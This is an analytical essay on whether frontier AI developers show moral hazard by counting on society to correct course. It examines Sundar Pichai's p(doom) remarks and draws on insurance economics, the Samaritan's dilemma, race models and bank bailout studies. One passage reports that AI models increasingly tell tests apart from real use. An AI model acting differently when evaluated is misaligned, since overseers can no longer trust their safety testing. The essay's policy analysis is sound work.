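# Moral hazard when AI developers count on society to correct course

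## The claim that humanity will correct course

In economics, moral hazard means taking less care because one expects somebody else to bear or avert the loss. The idea may apply to frontier AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some leaders of these companies say that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Some also say that governments, the public and rival companies will reduce the danger once it is plain. A developer that counts on this collective correction while building stronger systems every year may be less careful than one that expects no such help.

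Sundar Pichai stated this view briefly in June 2025, when Lex Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts an interview podcast, asked him for his "p(doom)". Pichai runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He still held both posts in August 2026, when Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

The term is shorthand for the probability that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field, destroys humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that both critics and optimists use it, and gave figures of up to 20% for Elon Musk and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. These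 are personal guesses, and they do not all describe the same event. Amodei's 25% was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could fall well short of extinction. Fridman's own figure was about 10%, and Pichai gave no number.

### What Pichai said in 2025

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai first answered that AI is a technology whose risks demand active thought, and that one has to "work very, very hard to harness it". He then drew a comparison with his own job. Whoever can align the incentives of a large organisation and get its people working towards one goal can achieve almost anything, he said, but it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way".

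Pichai then argued that if p(doom) is high, all of humanity will at some point line up to prevent the disaster, and so make more progress against it. He called this an irony and a "self-modulating aspect" of the problem, because a greater danger would bring a stronger response. He thought humanity could solve any problem it collectively put its mind to. So although he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", he was optimistic about p(doom) because he had faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment".

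Axios left out the remark about organising humanity when it quoted the passage, which changes how the argument reads. Pichai knew that no one is in charge of humanity. In his account, fear of a common danger gets people to work together, as a manager and a bonus scheme do in a firm.

The official transcript has two versions of the key sentence. The podcast opens with a clip from later in the conversation, transcribed as "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which taken literally denies that the risk is high. In the body of the transcript, the words "but that doesn't mean" are missing, so Pichai affirms that the risk is high. Two other transcriptions of the recording, Metacast's *#471* (2025) and CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026), include those words in the body of the interview too, so he almost certainly said them and someone edited them out of the official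 transcript.

Pichai most likely made a false start. He seems to have begun saying that his optimism did not mean the risk was low, then dropped the clause and started again with "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Metacast prints a comma at that point, though a transcriber's comma is weak evidence. The context is better evidence, because "Optimistic, but" would normally introduce a worry, and humanity would have no moment to rise to if Pichai thought the risk was low. The clip is therefore closer to what he said, although the body better conveys what he meant. Axios interpreted him the same way and presented the sentence as a concession from an optimist.

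### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises, and Pichai voiced some of them more fully than others.

| Premise | Pichai's wording | Forecast, or does somebody have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. High risk becomes visible. | Implied: he moves directly from high risk to the response | A forecast, but somebody has to test the systems and publish the results |
| 2. Visible risk aligns people. | "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case" | A forecast about how people behave |
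| 3. Aligned people can solve the problem. | "whatever it is, I think we can get there" | A judgement of ability; researchers and governments have to do the work |
| 4. They will do so in time. | "at some point" | A forecast, but somebody has to act early or slow the technology down |

Unlike a flood, a dangerous ability in an AI model may be visible only in tests, and the developer runs most of those tests. In June 2025, Axios reported, companies were voluntarily telling a few people in government what their models could do, and no outside body could compel them to. To that extent, the warning Pichai relied on had to come from companies like his. Whether people unite against a danger once they see it is an empirical question, but the incentive to leave the effort to others makes it less likely.

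Premise 3 depends on the unstated condition that the problem has a solution people can find and put into practice. Collective effort can do a great deal when such a solution exists, but nobody has shown that one exists for controlling systems much more capable than their makers.

Timing is the weakest part of the claim, judging by Pichai's own statements. His phrase "at some point" sets no date. Elsewhere in the interview he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Fridman had loosely defined as expert human ability across most main fields, would arrive slightly after 2030. He also said that by 2030 people would be dealing with the consequences of AI progress, good and bad, "in a big way". That left about five years for the danger to become obvious, for most of the world to agree about it, and for someone to find and apply a remedy.

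Because the premises form a chain, moderate confidence in each gives much less confidence in the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk without any correction is 30%, that a completed correction removes all of it and an incomplete one removes none, and that each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The whole chain then has a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of holding, and the remaining risk is 59% of 30%, or roughly 18%. If each premise instead has a 95% chance, the chain holds 81% of the time and the remaining risk is a little under 6%. Someone can therefore consistently call the underlying risk high and still be an optimist, but only if they are nearly certain of every step, including the timing.

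### Compute and competition in the same interview

About ten minutes before the p(doom) question, Fridman asked whether AI progress would hit a wall. Pichai replied that each year he considers a plan to use ten times more compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) over the following year, and asks himself whether progress will follow. He expected a lot of progress in the year ahead. When Fridman asked what was holding Google back, Pichai said it was compute.

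A few minutes after the exchange on p(doom), Fridman asked Pichai how Google had gone from being written off by analysts to "winning again". Pichai said he had merged two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, set up an infrastructure team to scale up computing, and brought researchers together in the same buildings. He said that things were moving fast, that people felt the pressure, and that he saw one of the biggest opportunities the company had ever had. He added that the aim was to develop AGI "responsibly".

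None of this directly contradicts the p(doom) answer. A company can race and also spend heavily on safety, and Pichai mentioned hard work on the risks before he mentioned humanity. The subject of that sentence is "you" in the official transcript and "we" in the other two, but on either reading it is hard to see how he could have meant to exclude Google. He did not say what the work consists of, how much would be enough, or whether it could include slowing down.

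His optimism rests on humanity's response, though he had just said that humanity is very hard to align. A leader can align a company like Google on a goal, as his account of the merger shows, yet he described no change in Google's plans that a "pretty high" risk would call for.

### The same view in 2023

Pichai had been reasoning this way for at least two years. In March 2023 Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Pichai said on the technology podcast *Hard Fork* that he liked the spirit of the letter but could not see how such a pause would work (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). When the hosts suggested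 that he could simply email his engineers, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" and added that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved".

This reply is serious, because if one company stops and its rivals do not, the stronger systems may arrive almost as soon from somebody else. But every company in the race can give the same reply at once. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three and a half years later, on 12 September 2026, the four biggest laboratories did all endorse a slower pace within nine hours.

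On the same podcast, Pichai compared AI to climate change. He said that both affect everyone and that "you can't unilaterally get safety in A.I.", and concluded that "the collective will come over time" to deal with it responsibly. Fortune (2023) called the remark "dangerously rose-tinted". The comparison is a weak basis for optimism, since decades of near-universal exposure to climate change have not produced a response that most climate scientists think adequate.

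Kevin Roose, one of the hosts, also noticed that Pichai wanted people to be concerned about AI and was less concerned himself because they were. Pichai answered that people get things wrong when they don't worry, and that he was hopeful because so many important people were "very concerned, and rightfully so." He said that he was concerned too. Roose had still found a weakness in the reasoning, because worry protects people only if it leads somebody to act, and nobody acts if everyone is reassured by everyone else's worry.

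Pichai was more doubtful in a television interview the following month. He told CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* that in one way society was not ready for AI, because institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves. This casts doubt on premise 4, which he later relied on. But he added that more people had worried about AI, and earlier in its life, than about any other technology he knew of. He also said that Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot, Bard, for further testing, to give society time to get used to the technology and the company time to build better safeguards. This is an example of a developer taking care without waiting for others to act, though the decision was about when to release a system and did not address how fast to build the next one.

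His view had changed little by May 2026, when he returned to *Hard Fork*. In *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), a transcript of that conversation, he calls public anxiety about AI natural and even healthy, because citizens who make their preferences known are "what causes action in society". He says Google is "a bit behind" on some kinds of coding and is working hard to catch up. When the hosts ask about a plan for when AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, he answers that responsible laboratories would consult widely, and that "we all have to avoid race conditions at those stages of AGI". This goes further than his earlier statements because it gives the laboratories something to do, but it puts that duty off to a later stage and shares it among all of them.

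### A forecast, a request and a claim about whose job it is

Pichai talks about society's part in three different ways in these interviews, and a listener can easily run them together.

Sometimes he makes a forecast, such as that people will care about AI risk and respond to it. A forecast turns out true or false, we can use past experience to judge how likely it is, and it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

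At other times he makes a request. "A.I. is too important an area not to regulate", he said in 2023, and added that it was also too important not to regulate well. CBS paraphrased him as saying that society must adapt quickly, with regulations, laws to punish abuse, and treaties between nations. A request is neither true nor false, but readers can ask whether the person making it helps to bring about what he asks for, and what he does in the meantime.

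He also told CBS that "it's not for a company to decide" which human values and morals AI systems should follow, and few people would want Google to settle that alone. The same reasoning is more troubling when applied to matters that a company does decide, such as how large a model to train next year.

None of these implies another. Governments may be likely to act even if the job isn't theirs alone, and they may fail at it even if it is. Someone confident in the forecast would also have less reason to make the request, since they would expect help anyway. The three can be hard to tell apart, as in the answer about the pause. "Getting governments involved" is literally a statement about what would work, but a listener could hear it as a call for regulation, or as a reason why the decision does not rest with Google.

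A critic can bring three charges against a developer that competes while predicting that humanity will correct course. The first is moral hazard, meaning that the forecast itself does harm because a company confident that others will catch the danger spends less on avoiding it or moves faster. The second is free-riding, which means benefiting from what others provide without contributing one's share. Here the benefit is the safety that regulators, outside researchers and more cautious rivals would provide at their own expense. The third is displacement of responsibility, which means treating another party, such as a government, as answerable for one's own conduct. A critic making this charge would say that Pichai treats the decision whether to use ten times more compute as somebody else's responsibility, even though he says he weighs it every year.

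## What moral hazard is, and whether it fits AI developers

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. By the late nineteenth century, insurers used it for the tendency of insured people to take less care of themselves and their property. For example, a warehouse owner with full fire insurance has less reason to pay for a night watchman, because the insurer would pay for a fire and other policyholders would cover the cost through their premiums.

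Economists took up the idea in the 1960s while debating health insurance. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why markets left so many medical costs uninsured. Mark Pauly answered in 1968 that insuring every cost might be a mistake, since people seek more treatment when somebody else pays for it. PennLDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a short history of the exchange, quotes Pauly's view that this response is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". All policyholders share the cost of a patient's extra treatment, so the patient has little reason to hold back. Arrow conceded the point in a reply.

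Despite its name, moral hazard doesn't require bad character. A critic who accuses a developer of it is making a claim about incentives, and the developer's leaders may be entirely sincere. Pauly wrote about what patients do once they need treatment, but the worry about AI, as with the warehouse, is that developers will do too little prevention before anything has gone wrong.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, explained that the problem arises when people share a risk and one of them takes actions that change the odds but that the others cannot see, so no contract can require those actions. For example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could watch the repairman work, the best contract would pay a fixed wage for an agreed effort. But the owner sees only when the machine fails, so the best available contract ties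 pay to running time. In Holmstrom's numerical example, the repairman then makes half the effort, the machine runs half as long on average, and the repairman carries a risk that the owner could have carried more easily.

Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the hidden action, even if imperfect, can make both sides better off. When moral hazard is present, the best accident insurance requires the insured person to pay part of each loss.

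### The conditions in the AI case

Moral hazard requires someone who chooses how much care to take, and other people who will bear or avert part of the loss but cannot fully observe that care or charge for it. The person choosing must also expect the help, because unforeseen help cannot change their behaviour.

Frontier developers choose how much care to take. They decide how long to test a model, how well to protect it from theft, how many people work on safety, and how soon to train a more capable one.

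Other people might also take on the loss. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, a government could compensate the victims, much as an insurer would. The government could also stop a dangerous model before it did any harm. Pichai's forecast is about this kind of prevention.

Outsiders can see some of the care that developers take, but not enough to measure it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and noted that most efforts to manage risk were still voluntary. They also reported that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Outsiders can read what a company plans to do, but may never learn how thoroughly it did it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that,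 as a result, regulators cannot verify safety claims and society bears risks that nobody has documented.

The comparison with insurance is poor in one respect, because society never agreed to insure Google or OpenAI. It does so by default, since it would suffer the disaster and would want to prevent it. When an insurer agrees to cover a building, it sets a premium, inspects the building and makes the owner pay part of any loss. These measures keep the owner careful, but AI developers face nothing similar unless a law imposes it.

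### How it differs from similar problems

People often use "moral hazard" for any case in which one party's risky conduct harms another. That is closer to an externality, which is harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A paper mill that pollutes a river imposes an externality on the villages downstream, whether or not it expects anyone to clean the water. If the mill dumps more waste because the villages have built a treatment plant, the extra dumping is moral hazard. A frontier AI developer may likewise impose an externality on everyone without expecting any help.

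Adverse selection differs from moral hazard in that it concerns hidden facts rather than hidden actions. For example, people who know they are ill are the most eager to buy health insurance, but they would be just as ill without it. A similar worry about AI is that the people least troubled by its dangers are the most willing to build it. On this view, expecting society to correct course has not made them less careful, because they were never worried.

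In risk compensation, a person who feels safer takes more risk, even if they alone bear the remaining danger. The usual example is a driver who puts on a seat belt and drives faster, although researchers dispute how often this happens. The belt protects the driver without passing the driver's injuries on to anyone else. A developer that trains larger models because it has invented better safeguards is in much the same position, at least regarding its own losses.

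Moral licensing is a psychological effect in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to a worse one. Someone who gives to charity may feel free to be mean later that day. A company might publish an admirable safety policy and then feel less guilty about cutting a test short. Neither is counting on a rescue, so a promise to withhold help would not change what they do.

The distinctions matter because each problem has a different remedy. A tax on harm can correct an externality even if nobody offers help, and better screening can reduce adverse selection. The remedies for moral hazard are closer monitoring, or leaving more of the loss with the party that chooses how much care to take.

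### The helper who cannot refuse

The economist James Buchanan explained in a 1975 essay why refusing to help, an obvious response to moral hazard, is difficult. He called this difficulty the Samaritan's dilemma. An article on the economics website Econlib summarises his argument as the claim that people are likely to take fewer precautions when others bail them out of risky decisions.

Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out Buchanan's game, in which a Samaritan decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work more or less. In each cell below, the first number ranks the outcome for the Samaritan and the second for the recipient, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

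| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping whatever the recipient does, getting 4 instead of 2 if the recipient works more, and 3 instead of 1 if the recipient works less. The recipient can see this and, expecting help, prefers to work less. The Samaritan then gets 3 and the recipient gets 4. The Samaritan would prefer the outcome with those payoffs reversed, but could bring it about only by threatening to refuse help, and the recipient has no reason to believe the threat.

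Buchanan also described a passive version, in which the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is working hard but will step in if that person stops. This is closer to the position of a government facing AI developers, because most governments would prefer to leave a careful company alone but would intervene if they saw a disaster coming. Two outcomes are then stable, hard work without help and little work with help. Whoever commits first can determine which one occurs, and a developer that is already moving fast has in effect committed first.

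Buchanan thought the solution was for helpers to bear some pain now to encourage better behaviour later. An essay in ProMarket, a publication on economics and policy, calls this strategic courage and says Buchanan feared that modern people had become too soft for it. Sescon describes two more practical remedies. The helper can announce strict conditions in advance, or hand the decision to an agent instructed to enforce them.

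The courage to refuse help is of little use when a catastrophe might kill everyone. A parent can let a spendthrift son go hungry for a week and a government can let a bank fail, but no government will let humanity die to teach an AI company a lesson, and every company knows it. Society would step in even without altruism, because it would also be saving itself. To be credible, a condition must either apply before the emergency, such as an inspection that a developer must pass before training a larger model, or penalise the company's owners afterwards without stopping the rescue.

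Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's own effort, and gives the example of a farming household that works four hours a day and still falls short of food. If the household receives more food aid than it needs, it might cut its work to two hours. If it receives a tractor and training, and has idle land to use them on, it might work eight. In AI, a government team that stands ready to shut down dangerous systems is more like the food aid, because it lets a developer do less. Better public methods for testing models are more like the tractor, because they make each hour of a developer's own testing more useful.

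### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much damage the expectation of rescue can do, and when it does none. A company spends c billion dollars on care, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1/(1+c). With no spending, the chance is 10%. The first billion halves it to 5%, and reaching 1% takes nine billion in total. A disaster would cost the company 100 billion dollars and everyone else 900 billion.

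A company that counts only its own losses chooses c to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, c + 10/(1+c). Further spending stops paying for itself when (1+c)² = 10, so the company spends 2.16 billion. If it counted everybody's losses, it would minimise c + 100/(1+c), which gives (1+c)² = 100 and spending of 9 billion. The gap between 2.16 and 9 billion is due to an externality, not moral hazard, because nobody has offered a rescue yet.

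Now suppose that outsiders avert 60% of the disasters that would otherwise occur, at no cost to anyone, and that the company knows this. At any level of care, its expected loss is now only 40% of what it was, so it minimises c + 4/(1+c) and spends 1 billion. The chance that a disaster threatens rises from 3.2% to 5%, but outsiders stop most of them, so the chance that one happens is 2.0%. People are safer than they were without the rescue, even though the company has cut its care by more than half.

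If the company wrongly believes that outsiders will stop 90% of threatened disasters, it expects such a small loss that even the first dollar spent on care would save it less than a dollar, so it spends nothing. A disaster then threatens 10% of the time. Outsiders still stop only 60% of these, so the chance of a disaster rises to 4.0%, which is higher than if there were no outsiders to help.

| Situation | Spending on care (billion dollars) | Chance that a disaster threatens | Chance that it happens | Expected cost to everyone (billion dollars) |
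|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue, company chooses | 2.16 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 33.8 |
| 60% rescue, company knows the rate | 1 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 21.0 |
| 60% rescue, company believes 90% | 0 | 10.0% | 4.0% | 40.0 |
| No rescue, best spending for everyone | 9 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 19.0 |
| Free 60% rescue, best spending for everyone | 5.3 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 11.6 |

A real rescue therefore helps even though it makes the company less careful, but a rescue that the company overestimates can leave people worse off than no rescue. In this model, a small overestimate does no net harm. If the true rate is 60%, the company must believe it is above 84% before the risk exceeds the original 3.2%. If the true rate is only 20%, believing it is above 36% is enough. The tipping point is 1 − (1 − r)², where r is the true rate. The same degree of optimism is therefore more dangerous when the rescue is weak than when it is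 strong.

Some of the reduction in safety spending is also efficient. When outsiders can stop 60% of disasters at no cost, each billion spent on prevention saves less, and the best level of spending for society as a whole falls from 9 billion to 5.3 billion. Not every cut in a developer's safety budget is a fault, because a society with good defences sensibly spends less on guarding each source of danger. The company in the example still cuts too much, reducing its spending to 1 billion.

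Those results change if the rescue is expensive, as it probably would be with AI. Halting a widely used technology would deprive people of income, medical advances and perhaps military security, and most of those people would never have worked for an AI company. Suppose each attempt costs outsiders 400 billion dollars, whether or not it succeeds. Once a disaster threatens, the attempt is worth making, because it saves 600 billion on average. The best spending on care rises to 7.9 billion, because avoiding the emergency is now worth more. But the company does not pay for the attempt, so it still spends 1 billion. The expected cost to everyone is then 41 billion, compared with 33.8 billion if no rescue had been possible and the company had known it.

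The Samaritan's dilemma arises if a rescue attempt costs between about 256 billion and 600 billion dollars. Society will then rationally make the attempt, but would have been better off if it could have convinced the company beforehand that it would not. Below that range even a costly rescue is worth having, and above it the attempt costs more than it saves.

The example also assumes that outsiders' chances of a rescue do not depend on what the company does, which makes the careless company look safer than it is. Outsiders get their warning from testing, which is part of a developer's care. Suppose that a company that spends nothing on care also gives no warning, and that the rescue rate therefore falls from 60% to 30%. The chance of an actual disaster is then 7%, more than twice what it would be with an ordinarily careful company and no rescue.

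### The objection that the developer would die too

The moral hazard argument assumes that a developer has less at stake than everyone else, which looks false for the worst outcome, human extinction. An insured warehouse owner is compensated after a fire, but nobody could compensate a developer for extinction. Its founders and staff would die along with their families, and its shares would be worthless. A developer that understood the danger would therefore have strong reason to be careful even without outside pressure. If it were careless anyway, the likely cause would be ignorance, because nobody can predict well what widespread use of AI will do over decades. Better research would then help more than stronger incentives.

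Game theory supports this objection. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that safety level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. They bear none of the harm to anyone else. Even so, when the risk is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing its plan), and the firms can sustain a slower pace that keeps level with safety. Faster progress in safety also favours the slower pace, because a firm gives up less by waiting for safety to catch up. Outside help can therefore encourage restraint.

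Their results are less reassuring when the risk is lower or firms can hide their progress. At low risk the firms race. At intermediate risk either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can keep new capabilities secret for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

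Sharing the danger gives a developer a reason to take care, but the developer can still take far too little. People at an AI company who fear for their own lives are counting only those lives, and perhaps their friends', out of more than eight billion. If 8,000 people own and run the company, their lives are about a millionth of those at stake. In the worked example, 1+c rises with the square root of the loss the company counts, so a company that counted only a millionth of the loss would choose a value of 1+c about a thousand times too low. It might still spend a great deal of money. Some people would also accept a 1% risk of death for a chance to cure most diseases or become enormously rich. They may be entitled to risk their own lives this way, but an AI developer would be risking everyone else's too.

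#### Disasters larger than the company

A developer could also cause a disaster that most people survive and that costs far more than the company owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a person treats any harm beyond their assets as if it cost no more than those assets. For someone with $30,000, causing $100,000 of damage is financially no worse than causing $30,000. Shavell also imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant that nobody should build, and then spend too little on safety.

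Shavell proved that if the law makes injurers liable for all the harm they cause, those with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth. The company in the worked example behaves the same way, and would spend nothing on care if it had less than 10 billion dollars to lose. Its owners' financial loss stops growing once the company is bankrupt, so they may lose the same amount of money from an accident that kills a hundred thousand people as from one that kills a hundred million.

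Liability insurance does not solve this by itself. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000 of damage, 70% of the premium would go towards harm the injurer would never otherwise have paid for, so it may be rational to buy little or no cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to frontier AI and concludes that a government would have to make insurance compulsory. Even then, insurance can bring back moral hazard in its original form if the insurer cannot observe the precautions taken. Shavell noted that a utility with insurance might train its operators less well if the insurer could not judge the training.

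#### The prize for winning, and the rival who would do it anyway

Competition can weaken the fear of a shared disaster further. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would strike winner and loser alike. In a simplified version, suppose that whoever deploys AGI first has an 80% chance of winning $500 billion and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the loser wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe if it happens. Going first is then worth $400 billion more on average than going second, however terrible the catastrophe is, because each company faces the same risk of it whether it goes first or second.

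If the catastrophe would cost each company 5 trillion dollars, the expected value is minus 600 billion dollars for going first and minus 1 trillion for going second. Both companies therefore race, even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the suicide region, and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also argues that a lesser disaster would not stop the race because the prize would still be there, which is close to the opposite of Pichai's forecast.

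Tan reaches such a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh mainly because they disagree about what a rival does when one company holds back. In Tan's race, the rival deploys regardless, so holding back gains nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can pause at any time, so one firm's restraint can give the other a reason to wait. Tan acknowledges an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, but replies that it describes the choice before a race begins. Tan also makes the strong assumption that second place is worth nearly nothing. Several companies now sell comparable models, and a runner-up can earn billions, although the prize for the first superintelligent system might be different.

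*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competition makes people take risks they would otherwise avoid. Participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. Participants stood to lose far less than a company or its staff would in a real catastrophe, so the result is better evidence of how a race changes behaviour than of whether fear of death would prevent that change.

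A company may also believe that if it does not cause the disaster, somebody else will. Pichai's reply to the proposed pause in 2023 rests on a worry of this kind. This belief has the same effect on a company's care as expecting a rescue. In the worked example, suppose there is no rescue, but the company thinks a rival has a 60% chance of causing the same disaster whatever the company does. Its own care then matters only in the other 40% of cases, so it spends 1 billion, the same amount as when it expected a 60% chance of rescue.

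#### What the objection leaves standing

A developer that bore the whole loss could still rely too much on a rescue. Suppose the company in the worked example would suffer all $1,000 billion of damage itself. With no rescue, it spends the ideal $9 billion, and the chance of disaster is 1.0%. If it believes outsiders will avert 90% of disasters when they will actually avert 60%, it spends $2.16 billion, and the chance that a disaster happens despite any rescue attempt is about 1.3%. Its interests match society's here, so the harm comes entirely from its mistake about the rescue. Similarly, someone who would die in the disaster has every reason to want it stopped but may still rely on others to stop it.

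### Where the term fits

Moral hazard fits AI developers best when society would survive the disaster and other people are already doing some of the work of protecting against it. For example, a company might release a model skilled at finding flaws in software, with few safeguards, because it expects security agencies and software firms to repair the flaws in time. Like someone with insurance, the company chooses how careful to be, while others pay for the repairs and cannot easily tell which tests it skipped.

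The term fits extinction more loosely, because nobody can pay for the loss afterwards and no one has agreed to insure against it. A developer can still take less care because it expects others to avert the disaster. That situation is closer to Buchanan's dilemma than to an insurance contract, and a mistaken belief that others will succeed may cause more of the harm than any shifting of losses. The term also fits a judgment-proof company loosely. The company takes less care because others will bear the loss, but they bear it because the company has run out of money, and they never offered to help.

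The term "moral hazard" does not fit a company that cuts its testing only because a rival is about to release a similar model, or one that has simply misjudged how dangerous its own system is. Such companies may be just as reckless, but promising them less help would not make them more careful.

Pichai's interviews support most of the charge of moral hazard, but nothing he said establishes that Google would build more slowly or test longer if he expected no response from society. If competition alone sets Google's pace, his optimism does not affect how careful the company is. The charge would then fail, though the danger to everyone else would be just as great.

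## Whether expecting rescue makes people less careful

Economists have studied whether expecting help makes people less careful in fields other than AI. They have measured the effect most thoroughly in banking, where rescues are common and regulators keep records of them, and have also looked for it among drivers, homeowners and insurers. Climate researchers have tested whether the prospect of a technical fix weakens people's will to cut emissions. The effect is clear in some of these fields and barely appears in others. Interviews cannot settle whether it occurs among AI developers.

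### Banks that expect a bailout

Comparing rescued banks with other banks would prove little, because authorities rescue only banks already in trouble, whether through recklessness or bad luck. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, tried to separate these causes by looking for circumstances that change a bank's chance of rescue without changing how risky the bank is.

*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), an early draft of a later paper, covers German banks from 1995 to 2006. In an average year, about 8% of the 3,517 banks were in distress, meaning that they could not have survived unaided. About three-quarters of these received new capital, and the rest merged with healthier banks. The capital came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from the government.

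Dam and Koetter used local politics to estimate each bank's chance of rescue. Rescues were rarer around state elections, apparently because voters disliked them, and more likely in states where distressed banks had often received help before. The researchers then checked whether banks with a better chance of rescue fell into distress more often.

An increase in the expected chance of rescue from one standard deviation below the average to one above made distress about two-fifths more likely, raising its probability from 6.6% to 9.4%. That is a very large change in expectations. In one version of the draft's model, it meant going from a 38% chance of rescue to an 89% chance.

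The method assumes that elections and past rescues affect a bank's risk only by changing its expectation of rescue. German politicians sit on many banks' supervisory boards, so an election might also influence lending directly. In the draft, however, the effect remained when Dam and Koetter left out the savings banks, which local governments own. A more serious limit for this report is that the result came mainly from small cooperative banks. Dam and Koetter found no effect among publicly incorporated banks, which most resemble a large technology company, but the sample had too few of them to rule one out.

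The draft also examined whether supervisors could counteract the effect. Warnings, the mildest measure, did not reduce it. Intervening in a bank's management, for example by rejecting an appointment, cut the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and fines cut it by a little less. The result for fines was more consistent across other measures of risk.

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) examines what happens when a promise of rescue ends. German savings banks once had a state guarantee, which commercial banks complained was an unfair advantage. In July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee. Because the change came from a legal dispute rather than a financial crisis, it is easier to separate the effect of losing the guarantee from the effect of hard times.

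Gropp and colleagues followed the business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. In their 2012 draft, which covers 87,702 borrowers, the savings banks dropped their riskiest customers after the ruling. The average borrower's Z-score, an accounting measure that is higher for safer firms, rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. That figure is the least certain, since another draft, *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking*, put it at 0.46 points. The changes were largest at the banks that had gained most from the guarantee and did not appear at German banks that had never had it.

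This is the strongest evidence that a promise of rescue can make an organisation less careful. It may understate the effect, because the savings banks could still rely on their associations' insurance funds. But taking less risk is not always better, and some of the firms that lost their credit may have deserved to keep it.

Part of the change came from the banks' lenders. Investors who expect the state to repay them have little reason to ask how a bank uses their money. After the ruling they demanded higher interest on savings banks' bonds, and the banks began to rely less on the kinds of debt whose price depends most on risk. Hett and Schmidt found the reverse during the 2008 financial crisis. Investors' attention to the risks of individual financial firms weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed. Governments did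 not rescue Lehman, but they then supported the financial system as a whole. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable change for non-financial firms.

A guarantee can also make a bank more careful, because borrowing cheaply makes the bank more valuable and gives its owners more to lose. Theory does not establish which effect is stronger. Gropp and colleagues concluded from earlier research that guarantees tend to increase risk-taking, but they called the evidence "far from unambiguous". One study they cite found that deposit insurance made banking systems less stable. Another found that government ownership had no robust effect on banks' fragility after allowing for differences in regulation and supervision.

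### Why companies take the same risk together

Dam and Koetter assumed that each bank ignores what other banks do. That is reasonable when a fund decides whether to save one bank at a time, but Pichai expects a general response once the danger is obvious to everyone. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models how companies behave when they expect that kind of rescue.

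In their model, banks fund long-term projects and may need fresh money in a crisis. A cautious bank keeps a reserve for this, so it invests less. A bolder bank keeps no reserve, borrows as much as it can short-term and grows larger, but cannot get through a crisis at normal interest rates. The central bank can save it by cutting rates, but a cut affects the whole economy, and much of the damage is the same whether one bank is in trouble or a hundred. The central bank will therefore cut rates only if many banks need help.

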